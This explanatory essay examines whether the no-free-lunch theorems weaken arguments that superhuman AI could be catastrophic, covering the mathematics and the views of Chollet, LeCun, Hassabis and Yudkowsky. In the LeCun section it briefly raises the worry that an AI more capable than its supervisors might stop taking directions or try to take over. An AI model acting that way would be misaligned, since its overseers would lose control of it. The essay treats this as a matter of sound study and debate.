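# Does the no-free-lunch theorem matter for arguments that AI could be catastrophic?

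## What the theorems say, and what it means to outperform humans

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about search and learning. Roughly, they state that no method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem and each problem counts equally. David Wolpert worked out the versions for learning in the 1990s, and in 1997 he and William Macready published the version for search. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) reports that Wolpert credited the name to the computer scientist D. Haussler. It also reports that some philosophers regard the results as a radical form of David Hume's problem of induction, which is that past observations give no logical guarantee about future ones.

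Some people use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that fears of an AI catastrophe are misplaced. Those fears usually concern a system that is better than humans at a very wide range of tasks, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument is that no method can be good at everything, so general intelligence is impossible. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, reports this argument and replies that exceeding human abilities requires a different kind of generality from the kind the theorems rule out. To judge this reply, we need to know exactly what the theorems average over and what it means to claim that a machine outperforms humans.

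### Eight sequences and two predictors

A toy example shows nearly all of the mechanism. A predictor receives two bits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess a third. Predictor R repeats the last bit it received, and predictor C always guesses 0. There are eight possible three-bit sequences. In the table, a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong guess scores 0.

| Sequence | R's guess | R's score | C's guess | C's score |
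|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each predictor is right four times, and any other rule would be too. The eight sequences form four pairs with the same first two bits (000 and 001, 010 and 011, and so on). A rule receives the same two bits for both members of a pair, so it must make the same guess for both. Because the members end differently, that guess is right for exactly one of them. This holds for all 2^4 = 16 possible rules.

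In half of the list (000, 100, 011 and 111), the third bit repeats the second, and R scores 4 while C scores 2. In the other half (001, 010, 101 and 110), R scores 0 and C scores 2. R leads by two in the first half and trails by two in the second, so their totals are equal.

Whether the deficit matters depends on how often each sequence occurs. Suppose the four sequences that end in a repeat have a total probability of q, shared equally, and the other four share the remaining 1 − q equally. R is right with probability q, while C is right half the time whatever q is. At q = 1/2, all eight sequences are equally likely and the predictors tie. R is right nine times in ten at q = 0.9, but only one time in ten at q = 0.1, where C is more accurate.

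R has a built-in assumption that bits tend to repeat, which it did not learn from the two bits. A learner's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that make it prefer some patterns to others before it has seen the data. C's inductive bias is towards zeros.

But an uneven distribution is not enough to make some rules more accurate than others. Suppose 000 and 001 each have a probability of 40%, and the other six sequences share the remaining 20% equally. After any two bits, 0 and 1 are still equally likely to follow, so all sixteen rules are still right half the time. A rule can be right more than half the time only if one ending is more likely than the other after at least some beginnings, and the rule's bias favors the more likely ending.

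### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the result for black-box search, in which the searcher picks a candidate (such as a wing design or a delivery route), finds out how good it is, uses that result to pick another, and so on. The notation below largely follows Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*.

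- X is the finite set of candidates and Y the finite set of possible costs. |X| and |Y| are the sizes of these sets.
- f is a problem, meaning a function that assigns a cost in Y to every candidate in X. There are |Y|^|X| such functions, and 𝓕 is the set of all of them.
- a and b are search algorithms. An algorithm is a rule that picks the next candidate from the candidates and costs found so far and never picks the same one twice.
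- m is the number of candidates tried, and s(f, m, a) is the list of m costs that algorithm a finds on problem f.
- c is a performance measure, any rule that turns such a list into a number. The lowest cost found is an obvious choice.
- k is any particular value of that number, and δ(k, c) equals 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they differ.

The theorem is that for every a, b, k, m and c,

Σ δ(k, c(s(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(s(f, m, b))),

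where both sums run over every f in 𝓕. Each side simply counts the problems on which an algorithm ends up with the score k. Dividing both sides by |Y|^|X| turns the counts into a uniform average, in which each function has the same probability of being the problem at hand. So the equality covers more than the mean: over the whole of 𝓕 any two algorithms have equally many triumphs, equally many disasters, and equally many of everything in between.

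*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, a forum explainer, illustrates the simple reason for this result with someone who fills in the function by rolling a die for each input. Knowing the first two rolls doesn't help predict the third. Likewise, if all functions are equally likely, the values already found are unrelated to those still hidden, so no search rule can use them to make better guesses.

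One surprising consequence is that, over all of 𝓕, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum than one that descends or one that picks at random. The result also holds for algorithms that make random choices. Its scope is limited, however, because Wolpert and Macready count distinct candidates tried, ignore computing time, and leave out methods such as branch and bound, which rely on knowing the cost structure of partial solutions.

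### When the tie holds

All algorithms can tie even when the average is over a set of functions much smaller than 𝓕. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that all algorithms tie on a uniform average over a set F if, and only if, F is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the inputs of any function in F, in any way, gives a function that is also in F. In symbols, f∘π (first shuffle, then apply f) belongs to F for every f in F and every permutation π of X.

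Igel and Toussaint illustrate the condition with four candidates and values of 0 or 1. Four functions have the value 1 at a single candidate and 0 elsewhere. Shuffling only moves the 1 around, so this set is closed. A search that checks the candidates in a fixed order needs one, two, three and four tries to find the 1 across the four functions, an average of 2.5 whichever order it uses. Suppose a fifth function is added, with the value 1 at both the first and the second candidate. The set is no longer closed, because a shuffle could move those 1s to the first and third candidates, and the set contains no such function. The search order now matters. Searching from the first candidate to the last takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 11 tries over the five functions, while searching backwards takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 13.

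Closed sets are extremely rare. Each one is a union of blocks, where a block holds all the functions that use each cost equally often. With four candidates and two costs there are five blocks (no 1s, one 1, and so on up to four), which makes 2^5 − 1 = 31 closed sets out of 65,535 non-empty sets altogether. In general the share is

(2^B − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1),

where B, the number of blocks, is the binomial coefficient "|X| + |Y| − 1 choose |X|". With eight candidates instead of four the share has already fallen to about 10^−74, as Igel and Toussaint (2003) calculated in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*.

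Rarity alone is a weaker argument than that number suggests. The problems people face aren't drawn at random from all sets of functions, so the closed sets, though rare, might be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint raise this worry and answer it with an argument about structure. Suppose that some pairs of candidates are neighbours and others are not, and that in every function in the set, the difference in cost between neighbours stays below a limit. Suppose also that this limit is smaller than the largest difference in cost between any two candidates in any one function in the set. Shuffling that function's costs can then assign the two most different costs to neighbours, which breaks the limit, so the set is not closed. A limit on the number of local minima (candidates better than all their neighbours) also means the set is not closed, provided the limit is lower than the largest number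 that shuffling could produce. Whether the problems people face obey limits like these is an empirical question.

If the condition is not met, it follows only that some algorithms differ on some performance measure. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer." It does not show which algorithm is better or by how much.

Igel and Toussaint proved that if each function f has its own probability p(f), all algorithms tie exactly when functions in the same block have the same probability. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls this property block uniformity. A distribution picked at random has it with probability zero. The requirement remains standard in the field. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) opens by stating that the theorem guarantees equal averages "only under uniform sampling of a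 function space closed under permutation".

The theorem still matters even though real problems are not uniformly distributed. Wolpert and Macready agree that they are not, but deny that this justifies any particular algorithm. A practitioner has to know the structure of the problems and choose a method that reflects it. If one averages over all possible *distributions* of problems, every algorithm again does equally well. Igel and Toussaint show that distributions on which all algorithms do equally well are exceptional, but Wolpert and Macready show that a difference in performance is no help to someone who does not know which algorithms do better.

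### The theorem for learning

Much of modern AI learns from examples, and a separate theorem covers that. Here X is a finite set of inputs, Y a set of labels, and f the true labelling, which the learner does not know. The learner receives a training set d of m inputs with their labels. A learning algorithm A is any rule that turns d into a guess about the whole of f. Let Φ be the share of wrong labels in that guess, counted only over inputs *outside* the training set. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed in effect that for any two algorithms A and B

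E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B),

where E is the expected value given the training set d, on the assumption that every labelling f was equally likely to begin with. After training, every labelling that agrees with d is still equally likely. With two labels both sides equal 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Someone has tried six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two could turn out in four ways. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one case, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in one case. Its average error across the four cases is therefore 1/2, whatever the first six kinds tasted like.

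The result depends on how one measures performance. It excludes inputs from the training set, where a learner could do well by memorising the answers. It also holds when each answer is scored as right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) found that under a quadratic loss, which penalises an answer by the square of its distance from the truth, some algorithms have an advantage over others without any assumption about the target.

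Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data, testing several methods on it and keeping the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible targets, the two procedures perform equally well. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert 2020) gives each procedure to an imaginary scientist and treats the scientists themselves as learning algorithms, since each follows a fixed rule from data to hypothesis. To the extent that a person, a laboratory or a whole civilisation goes from evidence to guesses by some rule, deterministic or random, the theorem applies to them as it does to machines, yet humans plainly manage to learn.

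Wolpert describes the uniform average over all learning situations as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and he is emphatic that the theorems don't imply the world is actually like that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further, arguing that treating all learning situations as equally probable amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because it removes every link between what one has seen and what one has not. They conclude that no algorithm that works from data alone is universal and that every such algorithm has some inductive bias, which is a more modest claim than that all algorithms are equivalent. They add that many standard methods take their bias as an explicit input, through a model the user chooses, and that one can sensibly ask whether such a method does as well as possible given that model.

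### Leads and deficits

The arithmetic of R and C holds in general. Write S(a, f) for the expected score of algorithm a on problem f, where higher is better. By the theorem, the sum of these scores over all of 𝓕 is the same number for every algorithm. Call it Z. Pick any set of problems B inside 𝓕. Then

(sum of S(a, f) over B) = Z − (sum of S(a, f) outside B).

Wolpert gives this formula for search. Write it out again for a rival h and subtract, and Z drops out:

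(sum of S(a, f) − S(h, f) over B) = − (sum of S(a, f) − S(h, f) outside B).

The left side is a's lead on B, and the right side is its deficit everywhere else. For R and C, on the sequences that end in a repeat, the identity is 4 − 2 = −(0 − 2).

An algorithm's total lead on some problems must equal its total deficit on the others, but that deficit can be spread over so many problems that it is tiny on each. If B contains n of the N problems and a leads by an average of L on them, then a trails by an average of nL/(N − n) on the problems outside B. For example, functions that take ten bits and return one have 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2^1024 of them, or about 1.8 × 10^308. An algorithm that leads by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, across a trillion of these functions has to trail by an average of only about 2 × 10^−297 on each of the rest. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm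 may beat another by a large margin on a few problems and lose by a small margin on a great many, without ever losing by a large one.

No one has to face the problems outside B, either. The expected score of an algorithm in use is the sum over all f of P(f) × S(a, f), where P(f) is the probability that f comes up. Problems with P(f) = 0 add nothing to the sum, so an algorithm's deficits on them don't lower its expected score. In Wolpert and Macready's geometric reading of the formula, an algorithm does well to the degree that it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it faces. (This is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend.) Because the expected score depends on P, success on a sample of problems is evidence about the next problem only if that problem comes from a similar distribution.

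### Absolute and relative generality

"General intelligence" can now mean two quite different things.

*Absolute generality* means performing well, or best, across all possible problems. Every algorithm, including random guessing, has the same average score over 𝓕, which is Z/N. An algorithm a performs well if S(a, f) is at least t for every f in 𝓕, where t is greater than Z/N. It performs best if its average over 𝓕 is higher than every other algorithm's. The theorem rules out both. No algorithm can perform best because the averages are equal, and none can perform well because scoring above Z/N on every problem would raise its average above Z/N.

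*Relative generality* means outperforming a stated rival across a stated range of environments. For the question of AI risk, the rival, h, is human. We leave open for now whether h is an average person, the best expert, a team with its tools or humanity as a whole. The range, H, is the human environments, meaning the problems and surroundings that people face. Even with h and H fixed, "a outperforms h across H" can mean any of the following.

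- The *average claim*: the sum of w(f) × S(a, f) over H is greater than the sum of w(f) × S(h, f) over H. The weights w(f) add up to 1 and express how often each environment comes up, or how much it matters.
- The *everywhere claim*: S(a, f) is greater than S(h, f) for every f in H.
- The *subset claim*: S(a, f) is greater than S(h, f) for every f in J, where J is a chosen part of H. J might contain only scientific research, or only the tasks that bring influence over other people.

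The everywhere claim implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. Suppose R is the machine and C is the human, with equal weights. If H consists of 000, 100, 011 and 111, the average claim is true, 4 against 2, but the everywhere claim is false, because the two tie on 000 and 100. If H consists only of 011 and 111, the everywhere claim is true. If H consists of 010, 011 and 110, and J consists only of 011, the subset claim is true even though R loses on average, 1 against 2. Likewise, a machine could be worse than people at most things but better at the few that people have reason to worry about.

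The theorem holds throughout this toy world, and each of the claims is true somewhere in it, so the theorem contradicts none of them. It *would* contradict both the average claim and the everywhere claim if H met the condition for a tie. For search, that condition is that H is closed under permutation and people meet its members equally often. Anyone who uses the theorem against a claim of relative generality therefore has to show that H meets the condition, and it isn't enough that 𝓕 does.

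The theorem doesn't support these claims either. If humans already had the highest possible score on every problem in H, nothing could outperform them on those problems, just as no predictor can outperform R when every sequence ends in a repeat.

### An average that favours simple environments

One well-known definition of machine intelligence seems at first to ask for absolute generality. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), scored an agent across *all* computable environments, that is, all surroundings that a computer program could simulate. Their measure is

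Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every computable environment. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes twenty bits to specify counts for 1/1,024 as much as one that takes ten.

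That makes universal intelligence a steeply non-uniform average, so the no-free-lunch tie does not apply to it and agents can differ in their scores. The preference for simplicity is still an assumption. Wolpert makes this objection to attempts to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory, the field K comes from. Such attempts show that some algorithms do better under a particular assumed prior, which is entirely consistent with the theorems.

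Universal intelligence also differs from outperforming humans. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) depend on how short an environment's description is, whereas the weights w(f) in the average claim depend on what people face and care about. An agent could get a high Υ by doing well in very simple environments that people never face, yet do worse than a competent human at office work. A system with a lower Υ than ours could still outperform us across H.

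## The case that no-free-lunch undermines the fear of superhuman AI

The AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun have both used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Chollet created Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was for years a chief AI scientist at Meta. Chollet rejects the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human abilities, and the theorem is one step in his argument. LeCun rejects the idea that superhuman machines would try to take over, but for reasons other than the theorem.

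### Chollet on the intelligence explosion

Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" appeared in 2017. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until the newest system far surpasses us. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the essay passage by passage and disputes nearly every step of its argument.

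Chollet first objects that this story treats intelligence as a property of a single brain, one that could increase while everything around the brain stayed the same. He then argues from the theorem that, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems, there is no "general" intelligence. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, he writes, it "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem."

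Chollet gives several examples of specialised intelligence. The AI systems of the time were specialised in tasks such as playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 categories, an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He doubts that a newborn human brain put into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. His reason is that the brain comes with built-in expectations about hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes that sit in a moving head. Even in a human body the brain is not enough, he says, since children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. He concludes that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and an environment, and that trying to increase it by improving only the brain is like trying to increase a factory's output by speeding up only the conveyor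 belt.

He also sees no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 have more impact in their field than people with an IQ of 130. In the passage, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), he gives Richard Feynman's IQ as 126 and James Watson's as 124. He adds that, out of billions of people, none has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, which welcomes such arguments, quotes a similar one from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who remarks that nobody with an IQ of 160 has managed to raise another person's from 70 to 100.

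The last step concerns systems that already improve themselves. Science, for example, leads to better instruments and computers, which speed up science. Yet Chollet thinks that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. He attributes this to bottlenecks. When one part of a system improves, another part starts to hold it back. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, an extract from an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he says that many very smart people today have enough brainpower but have never met a great problem at the right time. He concludes that AI will progress roughly linearly and will not explode.

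Running experiments can be a bottleneck in designing a better AI. Suppose that half the design time goes on thinking and half on experiments. A system that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the total time from 1 to 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, making the work almost twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed.

The no-free-lunch theorem plays no part in that calculation. Bottlenecks would slow down even an absolutely general intelligence, if one could exist, and the theorem would not create bottlenecks if there were none. The theorem does support the claim that an algorithm can be judged only relative to some distribution of problems, but Chollet's "specific problem" is much narrower than that. An algorithm can outperform another on a trillion functions and do only negligibly worse on each of the others, so the theorem alone can't show that intelligence has to be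 narrow.

The examples about AI are out of date. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says that current models are strong at both code and mathematics and that their reasoning keeps getting more general. And if, as Chollet says, much of human intelligence sits in books, computers and institutions, then an AI that can use those things can draw on that intelligence too, so what lone geniuses achieved with unaided brains is a poor guide to what it could do.

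In the essay, Chollet writes that "civilization as a whole" will create superhuman AI, over a very long time. He denies that such an AI could then quickly build a greater one by itself. In AI Podcast Clips' *What is Intelligence?* he calls science a superhuman, self-improving problem solver, and suggests watching it to learn how a superhuman AI might behave. If he is right that progress is linear, that is a reason not to expect a sudden leap, but continued linear progress would still eventually pass any fixed level, including the human one.

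### Generality within human limits

Chollet returned to the theorem more carefully in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He still says that any two optimisation algorithms, human intelligence included, are equivalent on average across every possible problem. But he adds that this average assumes a uniform distribution over problems, and that the tasks relevant to our universe aren't uniformly distributed, because the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether human intelligence extends to all of those tasks.

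Chollet answers it with an analogy to physical fitness. If researchers tested many people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would all correlate. The researchers would find a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores, as psychologists do with intelligence tests. Human bodies can also do things they did not evolve to do, such as climbing Mount Everest or skydiving. Yet even the fittest person is not adapted to the surface of Venus or to interstellar space. He thinks human cognition is likewise "general" only in a limited sense and unsuited to most conceivable tasks.

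Some of his examples concern ordinary human abilities. People plan poorly beyond a few years and struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple method of always going next to the farthest unvisited point.

These examples count against the view that human specialisation rules out superhuman machines. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. If a simple rule finds longer routes than people do, people have a lot of headroom on that task. A species whose abilities evolved for a few old purposes probably has a lot of headroom on newer tasks too. The examples don't show whether superhuman performance on any of those tasks would be dangerous, because finding long routes on a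 map doesn't give anyone power.

### LeCun's count

LeCun's best-known argument against human generality is a piece of arithmetic. In AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, another extract from a Fridman interview, he starts from the roughly one million nerve fibres that connect each eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre is either active or inactive. The brain then receives a million bits, and a visual task, such as deciding whether a certain pattern is present, is a function that gives a yes or a no for every possible input. There are 2^1,000,000 inputs and two answers for each, which makes 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (The transcript has 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of inputs.)

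The toy predictors R and C took two input bits, so there were only 16 possible rules. With a million input bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules, and the exponent 2^1,000,000 alone has 301,030 digits.

How many of these functions could a brain represent? LeCun later put the maximum at 2^(3.2 × 10^15). One gets this figure from 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, if 32 bits describe each one. A system that takes N bits to describe has at most 2^N possible settings and, if each setting computes one function, can represent at most 2^N functions. As a share of all the functions, the brain's maximum is

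2^(3.2 × 10^15) / 2^(2^1,000,000) = 2^(3.2 × 10^15 − 2^1,000,000),

which is zero for any practical purpose. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized" and feel general only because they can't imagine the tasks that lie beyond them.

The arithmetic is correct, but the same calculation applies to every finite machine. The table includes an AI model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at 16 bits each, and a hypothetical chess computer with one megabyte of memory.

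| System | Bits that describe it | Maximum number of functions |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain (LeCun's figure) | 3.2 × 10^15 | 2^(3.2 × 10^15) |
| Model with a trillion 16-bit parameters | 1.6 × 10^13 | 2^(1.6 × 10^13) |
| Chess computer with one megabyte | 8 × 10^6 | 2^(8 × 10^6) |
| All yes-or-no functions of a million bits | – | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

The brain's exponent is 200 times the model's and 400 million times the chess computer's. But this higher count doesn't make people better at everything. LeCun himself often points out that a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess.

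The count can't rank systems because it ignores which functions a system can represent and how often those functions are useful. R and C each follow exactly one of the sixteen rules, so their counts are equal, yet R is far more accurate when most sequences end in a repeat. LeCun's numbers are a vivid argument against absolute generality, but they are irrelevant to whether a machine could outperform humans in human environments.

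LeCun's second illustration, which he calls a nasty trick, is to cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnect the fibres in a random but fixed order. He says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart. The cortex's wiring has a built-in inductive bias, the assumption that nearby points are related.

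But the trick also shows why a no-free-lunch tie is unlikely for human vision. For search, such a tie requires a set of problems closed under permutation. If scrambled scenes were as common as ordinary ones, local wiring would have no advantage, but LeCun argues that it has a large advantage because it reflects "the locality of the real world."

### How few tasks a learner can learn

In a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun cites the theorem to argue that there can never be a completely general intelligence, because any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. The theorem is usually stated in terms of averages, which is not quite his claim, but a stronger result that is close to it follows from the same assumptions.

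Suppose every way of labelling the inputs with 0 or 1 is equally likely, and a learner has to predict the labels of n inputs it hasn't seen. Each of its guesses is then right with probability 1/2, independently of the others. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's), the share of labellings on which its error rate is at most 1/2 − ε can't exceed

e^(−2ε²n).

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10^−9. So whatever method the learner uses, its error rate is 40% or lower on fewer than one in 480 million labellings.

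LeCun is therefore right if "a small number" means a small share, but the absolute number can be huge. There are 2^1,000 ways to label a thousand inputs, or about 10^301, and one in 480 million of them is still more than 10^292. That could easily include every problem people have ever faced. The bound is the same for a person, a neural network and guessing by coin flip, so it doesn't favour humans over machines.

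### The exchange with Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of no-free-lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the distribution it learns. But by generality he meant that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and some can run any program.

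Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), denying that they confuse the two ideas. They say that humans have neither universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, nor the ability to learn anything computable, which is what Hassabis has in mind. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt is obvious, they argue that a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

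Hassabis's argument does have a gap, because a machine that can *run* any program can't necessarily *find* the right one from examples, which is what learning means. Unlimited memory doesn't help, because Wolpert's theorem for learning places no limit on the learner's memory or computing time. Enough data would help, but if all possible labellings are equally likely, the learner would have to see every input, leaving nothing to predict. Hassabis's criterion is also very easy to meet in theory, since an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could run any program. Neither his standard nor LeCun's helps to compare humans with AI, because almost any computer would meet his and nothing meets LeCun's.

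They also argued about chess. LeCun said on the podcast that "we suck" at it because people don't have the memory to search through all the branching sequences of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, but who has no chance against a program that isn't especially hard to write. Hassabis replied to LeCun that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Both points can be true, because people can have an unusually wide range of abilities and still fall far short of what is possible in many of them.

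### A superhuman system that is not "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise the usual definitions of AGI. They want a definition that describes something achievable, uses the word "general" consistently, and lets people measure progress.

The critics argue that no system could achieve Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. They appeal to no-free-lunch and add that a system spreading a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The theorem doesn't establish their conclusion, since universal intelligence isn't a uniform average over environments. Their case therefore depends on the energy argument, which works best if the system splits its effort evenly and practice at one task doesn't help with others.

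They object to other definitions on different grounds. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. They reply that this isn't general, because it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones. OpenAI's definition refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which they say would require testing on an ever-growing list of tasks. Even if both objections are right, they don't show that attempts to build such systems would fail. A machine that outperformed humans at most paid work would have the same effects on the world whether or not "general" was a good word for it.

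They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. An SAI system is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

This is a claim of relative generality. As before, let H be the human environments, h the human rival and S the score. Write a(f, t) for the system after it has spent time t learning task f. The human half of the definition then says that for every f in H there is some t such that

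S(a(f, t), f) > S(h, f).

That is the everywhere claim with time allowed for learning. The paper uses no-free-lunch to reject absolute generality, then sets the field a goal that almost anyone would count as superhuman. These positions are consistent because a system can lead on every problem in H and offset that by doing worse on other problems. The definition describes a goal without predicting whether or when anyone will reach it. But the paper criticises other definitions for being unachievable, so it presumably treats its own as compatible with the theorem.

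SAI is weaker than the everywhere claim in one respect, because the system doesn't need to have all its skills at once. It could learn to fold proteins without ever learning to do laundry, and the authors think such specialists will usually win. This matters less for software than it would for people, since a developer can copy a program and train each copy for a different job. The definition also sets no limit on t, so it covers both a system that needs fifty years to overtake human plumbers and one that needs an afternoon. Someone worried about AI would find the second far more alarming.

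### Why LeCun is not afraid

LeCun has said much the same himself. In his conversation with Manyika, he has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. In lecture slides, he has written that they will eventually surpass human intelligence wherever humans are intelligent. He tells Manyika, "So it's the word *general* that I just don't agree with," but he accepts the term "artificial superintelligence" because it implies nothing about how general human intelligence is.

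He does doubt that the technology is close. The Decoder quotes him calling predictions of AGI within a year or two "complete delusion", and he expects AGI to require new ideas beyond today's language models. Hassabis said in 2026 that AGI was possible within five years. The two men disagree about timing and method, but both expect machines to catch up with humans eventually, so no-free-lunch can't settle their disagreement.

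In the same podcast, LeCun explained why he does not fear such machines: "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." He told Manyika that future AI systems will be like a staff of research assistants who may be better at research than the scientists they work for. But "we will still be their boss", he said, because people build these tools to help themselves and will keep deciding what the tools work on.

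LeCun's argument about motives doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorem. S(a, f) measures how well a system does on a problem, regardless of what the system wants or whom it obeys. One could accept his view of motives and still believe in general intelligence. Anyone who rejects his view of motives won't be reassured by his view of the theorem, because LeCun already grants that machines will be more capable than we are.

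He likens the relationship to that between a PhD adviser and a student, except that the student is meant to become independent in the end. People who fear superhuman AI doubt that this difference would hold, because a system more capable than its supervisors might stop taking directions from them.

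## The case that conceding the theorem costs the risk argument nothing

LeCun expects machines to outperform people and objects only to calling them general. People who fear such machines can accept the theorem too, because an AI would not need absolute generality to be dangerous. Yudkowsky argued this in his 2017 reply to Chollet, which MIRI published. He agrees that no mind could cope with every conceivable universe, and writes that people "would indeed not do very well" in one where the future had no compact relation to the past. But neither people nor AI systems live in such a universe, so he sees no reason to care how badly either would do there. He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called it "not a promising sign" when someone uses the theorem to claim anything useful about the limits of AI.

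### A ladder of predictors

Chollet says that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem. Yudkowsky answers that some problems are much broader than others. His example is predictors that have to state the probability that the next flip of a possibly biased coin will be heads.

His narrowest predictor always says 73%. That is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. Laplace's Rule of Succession is broader because it learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

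(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The rule follows from assuming that the coin has a fixed chance of heads and that every value between 0 and 1 was initially equally likely. It gives a chance of heads of 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin's true chance of heads is 73%, the estimate gets close to that within a couple of hundred flips. The same rule also adapts to a coin with a 7% chance of heads.

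Laplace's rule counts heads and tails but ignores their order. If the flips keep repeating one head and two tails, it settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads, while a human soon notices the pattern and becomes nearly certain of every flip. Yudkowsky therefore ranks the human above Laplace's rule. He ranks Solomonoff induction highest. This theoretical method considers every computer program that could have produced the flips so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It would learn any pattern that a short program can generate, but no computer can run it.

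The table gives numbers for the lower part of the ladder. A predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened gets a penalty of −log₂(p) bits. The penalty for saying 50% is always one bit, and the penalty for a confident wrong prediction is many bits. The last column shows a pattern-spotter, which is a crude substitute for the human. It starts with half its weight on Laplace's rule and splits the other half equally among the 14 patterns of one, two or three flips that could repeat forever. It then uses Bayes's rule to shift weight towards whatever has predicted well.

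| 1,000 flips | Always 50% | Always 73% | Laplace's rule | Pattern-spotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 heads, no pattern | 1,000 | 841 | 846 | 847 |
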